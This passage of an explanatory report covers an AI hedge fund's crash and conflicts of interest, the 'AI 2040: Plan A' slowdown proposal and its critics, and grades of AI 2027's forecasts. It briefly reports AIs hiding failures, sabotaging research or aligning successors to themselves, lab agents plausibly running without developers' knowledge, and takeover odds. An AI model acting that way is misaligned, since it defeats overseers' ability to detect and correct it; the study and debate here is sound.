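About a week after the sale, the fund resumed investing with a $400 million bet. Its next disclosure was a 13F in November, the quarterly list of American-traded shares and options that large investment managers must file. Singh, in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, reports that the filing showed nine positions worth a total of $1.58 billion at the end of September. The largest shareholding was $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power.

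Two-thirds of the total was call options, which give their owner the right to buy shares at a set price. The filing lists each option at the value of the shares it covers, usually far more than the option cost, so the fund had much less than $1.58 billion at risk in these positions. AI stocks then fell again in October. SharonAI lost 58% that month, and every holding on the list was below its September price by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24*. The filing doesn't show whether the fund had sold any of them by then.

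On 19 November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* cited a Financial Times report that Aschenbrenner had discussed a "Situational Awareness 2.0" with banks and investors. The relaunch could involve new money in 2027 and renewed borrowing. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending after the crash. Jefferies had turned the fund down as a client before the crash because it was worried about the hedging. The fund's staff had grown from eight to about 30.

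In his letter of 24 November, which ran to more than 160 pages, Aschenbrenner said he had stopped borrowing and short selling, was not accepting new money, and was looking for a chief risk officer. He expected to sell short again one day and perhaps to borrow again, though less. He also predicted "full-on superintelligence in 2028" and combined revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI of over $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. He had not pushed back his dates after the crash. In 2024 he had expected superintelligence by the end of the decade.

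### How much money the fund had

Reports of the fund's size differ by a factor of two, partly because some give its net assets and others its market exposure. Net assets are what would be left for the investors if the fund sold everything and repaid its loans. Market exposure is the total size of the fund's bets, including those made with borrowed money.

| Report | Before the crash | Afterwards | What the first figure measures |
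|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Bunker, from the letter | About $40 billion | | Net assets |
| Delo | About $40 billion | Over $10 billion | Assets, with exposure of over $100 billion given separately |
| Singh, from CNBC | $45 billion | About $10 billion | "Assets" |
| Entrepreneur | About $30 billion | About $8 billion | Not stated |
| Faber | $24 billion | | Not stated |
| Hedgeweek, from the Financial Times | Over $20 billion | Over $10 billion | Money "managed" |

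The evidence best supports reading the $40 billion figure as net assets. According to the letter, net assets were just over $4 billion in January and grew almost tenfold in six months, with 90% of the increase coming from profits. A return of 439% would turn $4 billion into only $22 billion, but if investors had added $3.6 billion in January, the combined $7.6 billion would have grown to $41 billion, and 90% of the increase would have been profit. The exposure is also consistent with $40 billion in net assets, since positions of 2.6 times that amount come to $104 billion.

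A 67% loss on net assets of $40 billion would have left about $13 billion. A drop from $45 billion to $10 billion is a fall of 78%, so those figures can't both be net assets unless investors also withdrew billions. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* says the $45 billion included loans and private holdings, but that total then seems too small, because with net assets of $40 billion the fund's shares alone would have been worth $64 billion.

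Entrepreneur reports a fall from $30 billion to $8 billion, a 73% drop that is also larger than the one in the letter. A two-thirds loss from Faber's figure of $24 billion would leave $8 billion, so Entrepreneur may have combined estimates from different sources or dates. Without the fund's accounts, outsiders can't tell whether the investors had $24 billion, $30 billion or $40 billion at the peak. The percentage returns are more reliable than any of these totals.

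Reports also disagree about what the fund still held after the sale. Singh writes that it sold its public shares, but according to Freedom Bunker's summary of the letter, it sold only half of them. The 13F isn't enough to determine which is right, because it leaves out shares bought on foreign exchanges, such as SK Hynix in Seoul. At least one reporter was misled by the filing: Klotter (2026) wrote in *Nicht schon wieder* that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026. The 13F total did fall by that much, from $18.7 billion in an earlier filing (Freedom Bunker's figure) to $1.58 billion, but most of the drop probably reflects sales rather than losses.

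### Whether the forecast was wrong or the bet too large

If investors put in $100 and the fund borrows $200, it owns $300 of shares, three times its investors' money. If the shares then fall 24%, they are worth $228. After subtracting the $200 debt, the investors have $28 left, a loss of 72%. The fund now owns shares worth about eight times its investors' money, and to get back to three times it would have to sell $144 of them at the low price. If the shares later recover completely, an investor who put in $100 without borrowing has all of it back, while a fund that sold everything at the bottom still has $28.

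Both investors made the same correct forecast, but one lost most of her money because she couldn't wait for it to come true. Aschenbrenner's main predictions were about 2027 and later, but his lenders could demand cash within days.

His actual positions were more complicated because they included short positions, which reduce the risk if all shares move together. With 1.6 times the investors' money in shares and 1 times in short positions, a 20% fall across the whole market would have cost the fund only 12% of that money (32% lost on the shares it owned, minus 20% gained on the short positions). But if the shares it owned fell 32% while the shorted shares rose 16%, the fund would lose 67%. Such a loss also raises leverage without any new borrowing. After a 40% loss of this kind, the fund's total positions would have grown from 2.6 to four times its remaining money, which may explain why some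 reports put its leverage at four to one.

Poor risk management explains only part of the fund's losses, though Stanciuc concludes that it undid the fund and that "the lesson was not about the thesis". Much of the loss came from Aschenbrenner's choice of shares. He wrote that July "should have been a 50%+ drawdown", so even in his view, a properly built fund would have lost at least half its money. An investor can be right that AI will need far more memory chips and still pay too much for a company that makes them, or be right that AI will replace software companies but wrong about when other investors will start to believe it.

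July's losses are therefore very weak evidence about whether AI will be able to do a researcher's job in 2027, and so are the earlier gains. People who took the 439% return as proof of the essays made the same mistake as people who took the crash as a refutation. The fund's record is evidence of Aschenbrenner's judgment of share prices, which was excellent for eighteen months and then disastrous. It is stronger evidence of how he handles uncertainty, because a forecaster who gave serious weight to being wrong about timing would have borrowed less. He told investors in November that they had learned "how wrong we could be".

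### What a financial stake does to a forecaster

When the essays appeared, it was already public that Aschenbrenner hoped to profit from his ideas. Later that month, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called him an AI investor and "not a disinterested party", three months before the fund was officially founded.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics wondered whether Aschenbrenner's fund was just a way to profit from dubious predictions. It also reported that his friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called the fund a "theory of change", meaning that success in finance would give Aschenbrenner a credible voice there.

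There is good evidence that he believed what he wrote. Residual Research reports that he put nearly all his own wealth into the fund, and he kept the same forecast after it cost him a fortune. But most of the money belonged to other people, and hedge fund managers usually take a share of investors' profits without refunding a share of their losses, which rewards large bets. He also had a conflict of interest, even if he believed his forecast. The July invitation to add money was probably sincere, but it came while the fund was losing heavily and could have used the cash. According to the letter, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, has asked about July. Delo reports that its inquiry covers how the fund communicated with investors.

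Having money at stake is also an imprecise penalty for errors, because a fund's returns depend on prices, and prices depend on what other investors believe. A fund can profit from a false forecast by buying early and selling to investors who come to accept it, and it can go broke on a true one if they reject it for long enough. A fund manager therefore has a reason to persuade people whether or not he is right, and Aschenbrenner was unusually good at it. The Straits Times noted that investors studied his quarterly filings for clues about the next big AI trade.

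Aschenbrenner's forecasts can make money for his fund before anyone knows whether they are true. SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50% within days of his November letter spreading online, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. If the fund still owned all the shares it had held in September, they were worth about $165 million in mid-November, and a 50% rise would have added around $80 million. Aschenbrenner had written the letter for his investors, and a stock analyst posted it, so the rise isn't evidence that he set out to move the price.

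He has also made public forecasts while trading. In a New Yorker interview that November, he said 2027 would be "the last year that anything in modern life still feels a little normal", as quoted in ponder's *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I*. According to Delo's account of the interview, he expected AI progress to run five to ten times faster in 2027. His letter to investors gave a lower estimate of about three times, with a range from two to six, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

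The fund's most serious conflict of interest involves Anthropic. The fund invested in an early 2025 round that valued the company at $60 billion, and its shares had risen 14.8-fold by the time Anthropic went public in November 2026. Aschenbrenner is married to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Dario Amodei. He disclosed this in the letter, said that trades in Anthropic now need advance approval, and wrote that the couple never discuss confidential company information. The disclosure lets investors take the conflict into account, but they can't verify what the couple discuss in private.

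He also forecast that Anthropic's annualized revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* puts analysts' average forecast for the company's full-year 2027 revenue at $130 billion. When revenue grows fast, the full-year total is lower than the annualized figure at year's end, but that explains only part of the gap.

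His financial stake doesn't always give him a reason to favor rapid progress. He wrote that serious regulation would "likely be good for the AI trade", because he expected progress, even if slowed, to exceed what share prices implied. He also gave a 10% chance that governments would shut AI down completely after a catastrophe, and thought shares could then fall 80%. The fund could also lose if the government followed his 2024 advice and took charge of AGI, since that might leave less profit for Anthropic's shareholders.

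Skeptics can have the same conflict. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against popular markets, announced in November that he held large bets against Nvidia and other chip companies. Those bets would gain value if he convinced people that AI was overvalued.

Other authors have had different financial stakes. Kokotajlo was willing to lose his OpenAI equity to stay free to criticize the company, and losing it would have left him with less to gain from OpenAI's success. The AI 2027 team's bets with skeptics are for hundreds of dollars, too little to change anybody's behavior or to show great confidence. But the largest bet depends on how accurate the scenario turns out, and persuading investors in the meantime won't help either side win.

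## July 2026: the AI 2027 team recommends a delay until 2040

The AI 2027 team published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, giving it a policy of its own to defend. Four of the plan's six authors, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on AI 2027. The other two are Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the plan and its supplements, Larsen started the project and had the final say. Scott Alexander wrote some passages, but he and the team left his name off, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely.

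Critics had complained that AI 2027 offered no practical way to avoid the disaster it described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, called its slowdown ending more a "hail mary pass" than a strategy. The AI Futures Project also thought that most AI policy proposals stop looking workable once somebody tries to write a detailed, believable story in which they succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny" and decided to apply it to a proposal of its own.

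The team recommends that governments adopt Plan A, and it considers the story's events after adoption a prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that is in its own interest.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In 2029, after an election dominated by AI, the American president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Both countries declare their chips, admit inspectors and stop all training of new models, though companies can keep running the ones they have. Most other countries join by the end of the year. Research resumes in 2030, in public and at a regulated pace, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and regulators halt progress at that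 level. They allow a careful advance to superintelligence in 2040.

| Part of the plan | What it should prevent | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement | Each country racing because it fears the other | Both fear uncontrolled AI more than they want to win |
| Tracking and inspecting chips | A secret project | Inspectors can find nearly all chips, and the rest are too few to matter for years |
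| Public research | Hidden dangers, and secret loyalties built into models | Published methods don't help cheats too much |
| Many companies at the frontier | A few people controlling all the most powerful AI | Regulators can supervise dozens of developers |
| Mutually assured compute destruction | A sudden race if the deal collapses | Governments can detect cheating quickly and will destroy data centers over it |
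| Pause at expert level | Superintelligence that nobody knows how to align | Expert-level AIs help honestly with the research |

Inspection is possible because training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips, and only a few factories can make them. Hamamoto reports that companies first declare purchases of more than 10,000 H100 equivalents, and that within a year governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power. The governments can't trace about 1% of sales, mostly because of smugglers. They find half of those chips with satellite images and offer cash and amnesty for the rest. Alexander gives a slightly different figure, writing that governments can locate 98.5% of existing chips.

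The team estimates that a secret project would have at most about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal. In *Plan A*, a post on unsettled questions, Larsen (2026) estimates that cutting computing power to a tenth makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same pattern holds down to a thirtieth, an explosion that would have taken one year would take about 14. At the low end of Larsen's interval, it would take just over six years, so a project that began in 2030 could finish well before 2040. In a reply under Mowshowitz's survey, a team member put the chance that a secret project would surpass top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%.

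Publishing research would also make inspection easier. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Customers' conversations would also stay private. Outsiders could see, for example, whether a company was training its models to serve its chief executive. Companies would also have less reason to look for breakthroughs, because their rivals would get them free. But people running a secret project could read the same publications. Governments can switch off a data center but can't recall a published method, so the plan aims to limit this risk by getting most progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms.

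*AI 2040* gives more detail on how governments would see each other's research than on how they would act on it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the proposal contains no decision procedures. If American regulators consider a new model safe and Chinese regulators don't, transparency lets them have an informed argument but doesn't resolve their disagreement.

### Dry tinder

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson describes another danger of relying on larger training runs. The deal holds back software while chips accumulate. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The team estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks (365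 days ÷ 5²). In 2040 it would take about 14 hours (365 days ÷ 5⁴).

The team proposes mutually assured compute destruction as a remedy. America would build its new data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. A country that broke the deal should then lose the computing power it needed to benefit from doing so.

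Davidson doubts that governments could detect cheating and respond within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to respond. Nuclear deterrence keeps each side from striking because the other would strike back, but this plan requires the victim of cheating to strike even though it will lose its own data centers in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that AI systems could order the strikes without human approval, although the plan is meant to keep people in control.

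This is the most damaging technical objection to the plan, because the safeguard is least believable when the danger is greatest. Davidson is still sympathetic to a slowdown, but he leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. Larsen replied the next day that limiting computing power would address the problem and be easier to enforce, and he wanted somebody to write a scenario of that version. Davidson admits that his alternative also has a drawback, since larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that don't.

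### Why a decade

AI 2027's hopeful ending allowed a few months for alignment. Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox several reasons why that is too short. A clever misaligned AI can hide its failures until it is too late to fix them, so researchers can't simply test, repair and test again. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Safe methods may also need more computing power, and so more time.

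He wasn't sure even ten years would be enough for human researchers, but he thought a billion honest AIs with the same ability, thinking 100 times as fast, could plausibly finish the work in a few years. This argument assumes that people can already align AIs of that level, or at least tell which ones to trust. The plan allows the pause to continue if they can't.

Alexander argues that a much longer delay has its own risks. Arms control agreements tend to break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A secret project would have more time to succeed. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. The team put the chance of the deal collapsing or badly degrading before 2040 at about 50%.

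### How Plan A compares with the alternatives

Lifland estimated how each of the main strategies would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. The figures in the table come from Hamamoto. Takeoff is the period from the full automation of coding to AI capable of taking over. The last column gives the range across five of the authors.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
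|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI to gain time | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate at home | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading lab spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but was confident that Plan A was substantially better than Plans B to D. The team also describes Plan S, an indefinite halt, which Larsen considers a possible competitor to Plan A. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, lower than Lifland's estimate, but still compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

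Recommending something so unlikely can make sense. By Lifland's estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall chance of a takeover by 0.47 points (1% × 47). Moving a point from Plan D to domestic regulation would lower it by only 0.2 points. But if winning support for domestic regulation were three times as easy, campaigning for it would do more good.

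### What Washington could do alone

In *AI 2040* the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. By late July, Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In August, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI, the team spent about a week working out how to do this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options:

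1. Companies temporarily stop improving their models. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
3. Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
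4. Independent assessors estimate the risk of catastrophe at each company, and the government sets a limit.

The government would start with the simplest option and adopt either the second or the third on the way to the last. The second option requires companies to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from capabilities research. A company that used the share meant for safety research to improve its models would fund the work alone and give its competitors the results.

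The third option would delay when AIs could sabotage research or align their successors to themselves, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. It would also have little downside if AI did not speed up research much, so skeptics have less reason to oppose it.

The team considers a risk limit the best system in principle, because companies would have to slow down only when advancing was unsafe. It gives the example of a limit of about 1% a month for each company, at which three companies would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. The team calls this "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It accepts this level of risk in its example because it estimates that racing would bring a 75% risk, and because it wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

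A risk limit would also depend on the judgment of assessors. Companies would pressure them, and a hostile government could misuse them. Proving that an assessor's estimate was biased is much harder than proving that a company exceeded its computing allowance. Brundage's auditors would face similar pressure, but the assessors would have a harder question to answer, because nobody has a tested way to tell a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe from a 3% one.

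The team estimates that China is four to eight months behind American companies but would need about a year to catch up if they stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying them. Domestic regulation could therefore provide about a year at most before China caught up. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take longer than that, so by the team's estimates, domestic regulation reduces the danger but doesn't replace a deal with China.

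### Fairy tale or minimum standard

Semafor's reviewer liked the economic optimism but wrote that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale", in which world leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Friedman made the objection more precise in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on.

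The objection is right about the American half of the deal, but the team did try to justify China's half. In the story, China worries about losing control of AI and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. That tie troubles Davidson. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's AI computing power and China has 8%. By 2040, the United States has 35%, China has 20%, and everyone has the same algorithms. If the deal then failed, China would be in a much stronger position than if nobody had signed it. Keeping China further behind would make the deal more acceptable to the United States but less so to China.

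A commenter under the AI Futures Project's launch post saw another gap in the scenario, which leaves the AI companies in private hands. He argued that American leaders would probably take over the companies if they came to believe that superintelligence was near and dangerous. Aschenbrenner had predicted something similar in 2024.

Alexander defends Plan A as a minimum standard for other proposals. He says that when a politician proposes banning data centers, or weakening safety rules to compete with China, people should ask where that would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. This is a more useful test of a politician's vision than of a bill, because a modest measure that Congress might pass can be worth more than a better one that it won't. Mowshowitz responds to the charge that the plan is naive by citing the 2020 pandemic, when lockdowns and trillions of dollars in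 cash payments went from unthinkable to normal within weeks. The example shows that politics can change suddenly, but governments mostly acted on their own in 2020, while Plan A needs two rivals to change together.

Other critics dislike the society in the story. The economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, as Rodriguez and Cox report. Hamamoto, using an October copy of a document that the team keeps revising, puts employment at 17% in 2038. Fees on chips and robots pay for a citizen's dividend, which rises from $45,000 per American adult in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. People in other countries get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The team calls that gap a concession to political reality and doesn't claim it is fair.

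*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the wealth people happen to have before AGI would turn into permanent property rights over other galaxies, leaving a rich but permanent underclass. Its author would still be grateful for the rest of the scenario. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) doubts the economics even if the technology arrives on time. Mowshowitz concedes that the growth may be too fast but thinks a slower economy wouldn't much change the recommendations. He is right about the safety measures, but slower growth matters more for the dividend because it would leave less money to replace lost wages.

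### Whether a campaigner can still forecast

Kokotajlo told Semafor that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped savvier people would turn it into a more compelling plan. He told Axios it was still good to recommend the right thing even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. But the team has also tried to persuade people itself. Hamamoto reports that it published a one-page policy summary in September and that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30.

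Supporters of the plan still treat the team as forecasters. Mowshowitz introduces the plan by citing Kokotajlo's record and Greenblatt's second place among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest. Those results are a reason to take the team's views on AI progress seriously, but they are weak evidence of whether China would sign a treaty. Larsen admits that American governance is further outside the team's expertise.

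Richard Ngo, who advised the team on drafts, argued that mixing the two roles made the text hard to interpret. He called it an "optimistic forecast", in which readers can't distinguish what the authors want from what they included for realism. The handover to AI in 2040 is the clearest case. Ngo would prefer a slower handover, and so would the authors, according to Mowshowitz. Larsen responded that a supplement separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones, but most people who hear of *AI 2040* will never open it. Ngo also suggested removing the dates. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then have attacked the plan for having none.

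Campaigning also gives the team a reason to predict that AI will arrive soon, since a near date makes delay more urgent, as its forecasts of November 2026 did. The best evidence that it still tries to forecast honestly is that it publishes numbers that hurt its case. It gives its plan at most a 15% chance of adoption and says the deal is as likely as not to fail by 2040, which an advocate who cared only about persuasion would be unlikely to announce. Kokotajlo has also kept revising his estimates. Lawfare notes that he soon changed his estimate of the chance that policymakers would adopt the plan, and in late July he put it at 5–20%.

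Most of the other predictions in *AI 2040* can be tested only if governments adopt Plan A, whereas people can score *AI 2027* by waiting. The authors consider non-adoption by far the most likely outcome, in which case nobody will learn whether the plan would have produced 50% growth or aligned superintelligence.

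## AI 2027 checked against events, and its authors' changing dates

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put many numbers in AI 2027 so that people could grade it later, and they have done much of the grading themselves. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), they concluded that AI was advancing at about 65% of the speed the scenario had predicted. Nine months later, they wrote that AI was speeding up AI research more than the scenario had predicted for that date, and that the intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027 after all.

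### The grades for 2025

For each numerical prediction, the team estimated a pace of progress, which is 1 if events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. In the story, for example, an AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so by a simple calculation the pace was a third.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened | Result |
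|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
| METR's 80% time horizon | A typical model run that reaches the Superhuman Coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times that pace | On pace |
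| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising through 2025 | About the level first assumed for the story's opening | Behind |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Similar growth, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |

The best SWE-bench score had been 72% at the start, so the team expected a gain of 13 points, but the score rose by 2.5. Participants in a survey on AI in 2025 were also too optimistic, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the best score was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, whereas AI 2027's forecast of OpenAI's revenue was close.

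The result for research matters most for the takeoff. The team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping with research in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of the year was no higher than what it had originally assumed for the start.

The overall score depends on the averaging method. The team averaged within each category, then across categories, and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figures for the good reason that seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, while the main uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of computing power produces.

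The choice changes the forecast substantially. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and places its takeoff 21 to 33 months later, between January and December 2027. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from May 2027 to July 2028. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the 65% estimate later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

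Most of the predictions without numbers also passed, but the team graded them less strictly. It conceded that one passage, about companies training models to follow written principles, was already true when it was published. The team had expected OpenBrain's rivals to be three to nine months behind, but now thought the leading American companies were within two months of each other. A commenter asked how the team could measure such a lead without saying who was ahead. No outsider has graded AI 2027 as systematically, so the 65% depends on the team's own choice of claims and weights and, for research speed, on its own estimates.

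They later raised the score, to about 75% by July 2026 and 70–90% in August.

### The story's claims for 2026

Coding agents are the easiest part of the 2026 forecast to recognize in real events. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though it calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of making training code run faster, Anthropic's best result rose from about 3 times the original speed to 52 times in a year. No outsider has audited these figures, and Anthropic published them just after filing to go public. Outside the labs, the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity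 more than doubled after late 2025, according to Anthropic.

AI 2027 is about faster research, though, which is harder to measure than code. In the story, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. A randomized trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that AI was as valuable as every employee working four times as fast, and considered that very unlikely.

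The time horizon can't settle the question, because METR can reliably measure horizons only up to 16 hours. In a typical run of the original timelines model that matches the story's dates, the 80% horizon is about three working weeks by the end of 2026.

Revenue is ahead of the scenario, in which the leading company reaches $55 billion a year in 2026. Anthropic had reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, made up an increasing share of the total.

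AI 2027 also has its leading company worth $2.5 trillion in 2026, and the real figure is probably still lower. If Anthropic had issued no new shares after its $60 billion funding round, the rise in its share price would have made it worth about $890 billion when it went public in November. To reach $2.5 trillion, it would have needed almost three times as many shares as it had at that round.

The team wrote in February that AIs were very good at helping human hackers, but that nobody knew how well they could hack on their own. That became much clearer with the Hugging Face attack five months later. AI 2027 includes nothing like that attack in its account of 2026.

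*AI 2027* also predicted that publicly available AIs would no longer behave as shockingly as they had in 2023 and 2024. Its authors named one possible counterexample from 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the labs plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without their developers' knowledge. The scenario seems to have underestimated how soon and how visibly AIs would misbehave.

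For late 2026, AI 2027 describes turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers, while people who can manage teams of AIs prosper. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is in the direction the story describes, but the figure covers many occupations besides programming.

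### How the dates moved

The milestones in this table differ because the team kept changing which one it forecast. For every date, the team assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031 | Kokotajlo had moved from 2027, largely because of the timelines model |
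| February 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 | Early 2030s | Later: slow benchmark gains, less help from AI than assumed, a corrected and then a new model |
| April 2026 | Earlier than in February | Earlier than in February | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | January 2030 | Slightly earlier: new methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | 2027 | Much earlier: METR's report on Anthropic |

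In February, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after coding was automated, and Lifland expected it about two years after. In August, Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts later, put the Automated Coder at January 2029. The August medians were very uncertain, with Lifland's 80% range running from June 2027 to October 2070.

Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something new, and moves in both directions are a better sign than a steady drift, which would suggest that they were ignoring the trend in their own errors. The size of the November move is harder to accept because most of it came from one report, and the public can read only part of the evidence behind it.

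### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and studied data on training, computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

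METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

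Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 times as fast, which would mean almost nothing had changed, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. To explain this, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

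A public document about an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The staff it interviewed said AI mostly assisted researchers and didn't yet do their work alone. In informal polls, users of the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive with it as without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these polls little weight because people answered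 them with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

The index may also exaggerate how much the models have improved at work in general, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and was not confident in the answer.

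Anthropic had the right to remove any private information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that its full report was about 100 pages long. The public version leaves out the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* says the redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld information from METR. METR could say that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

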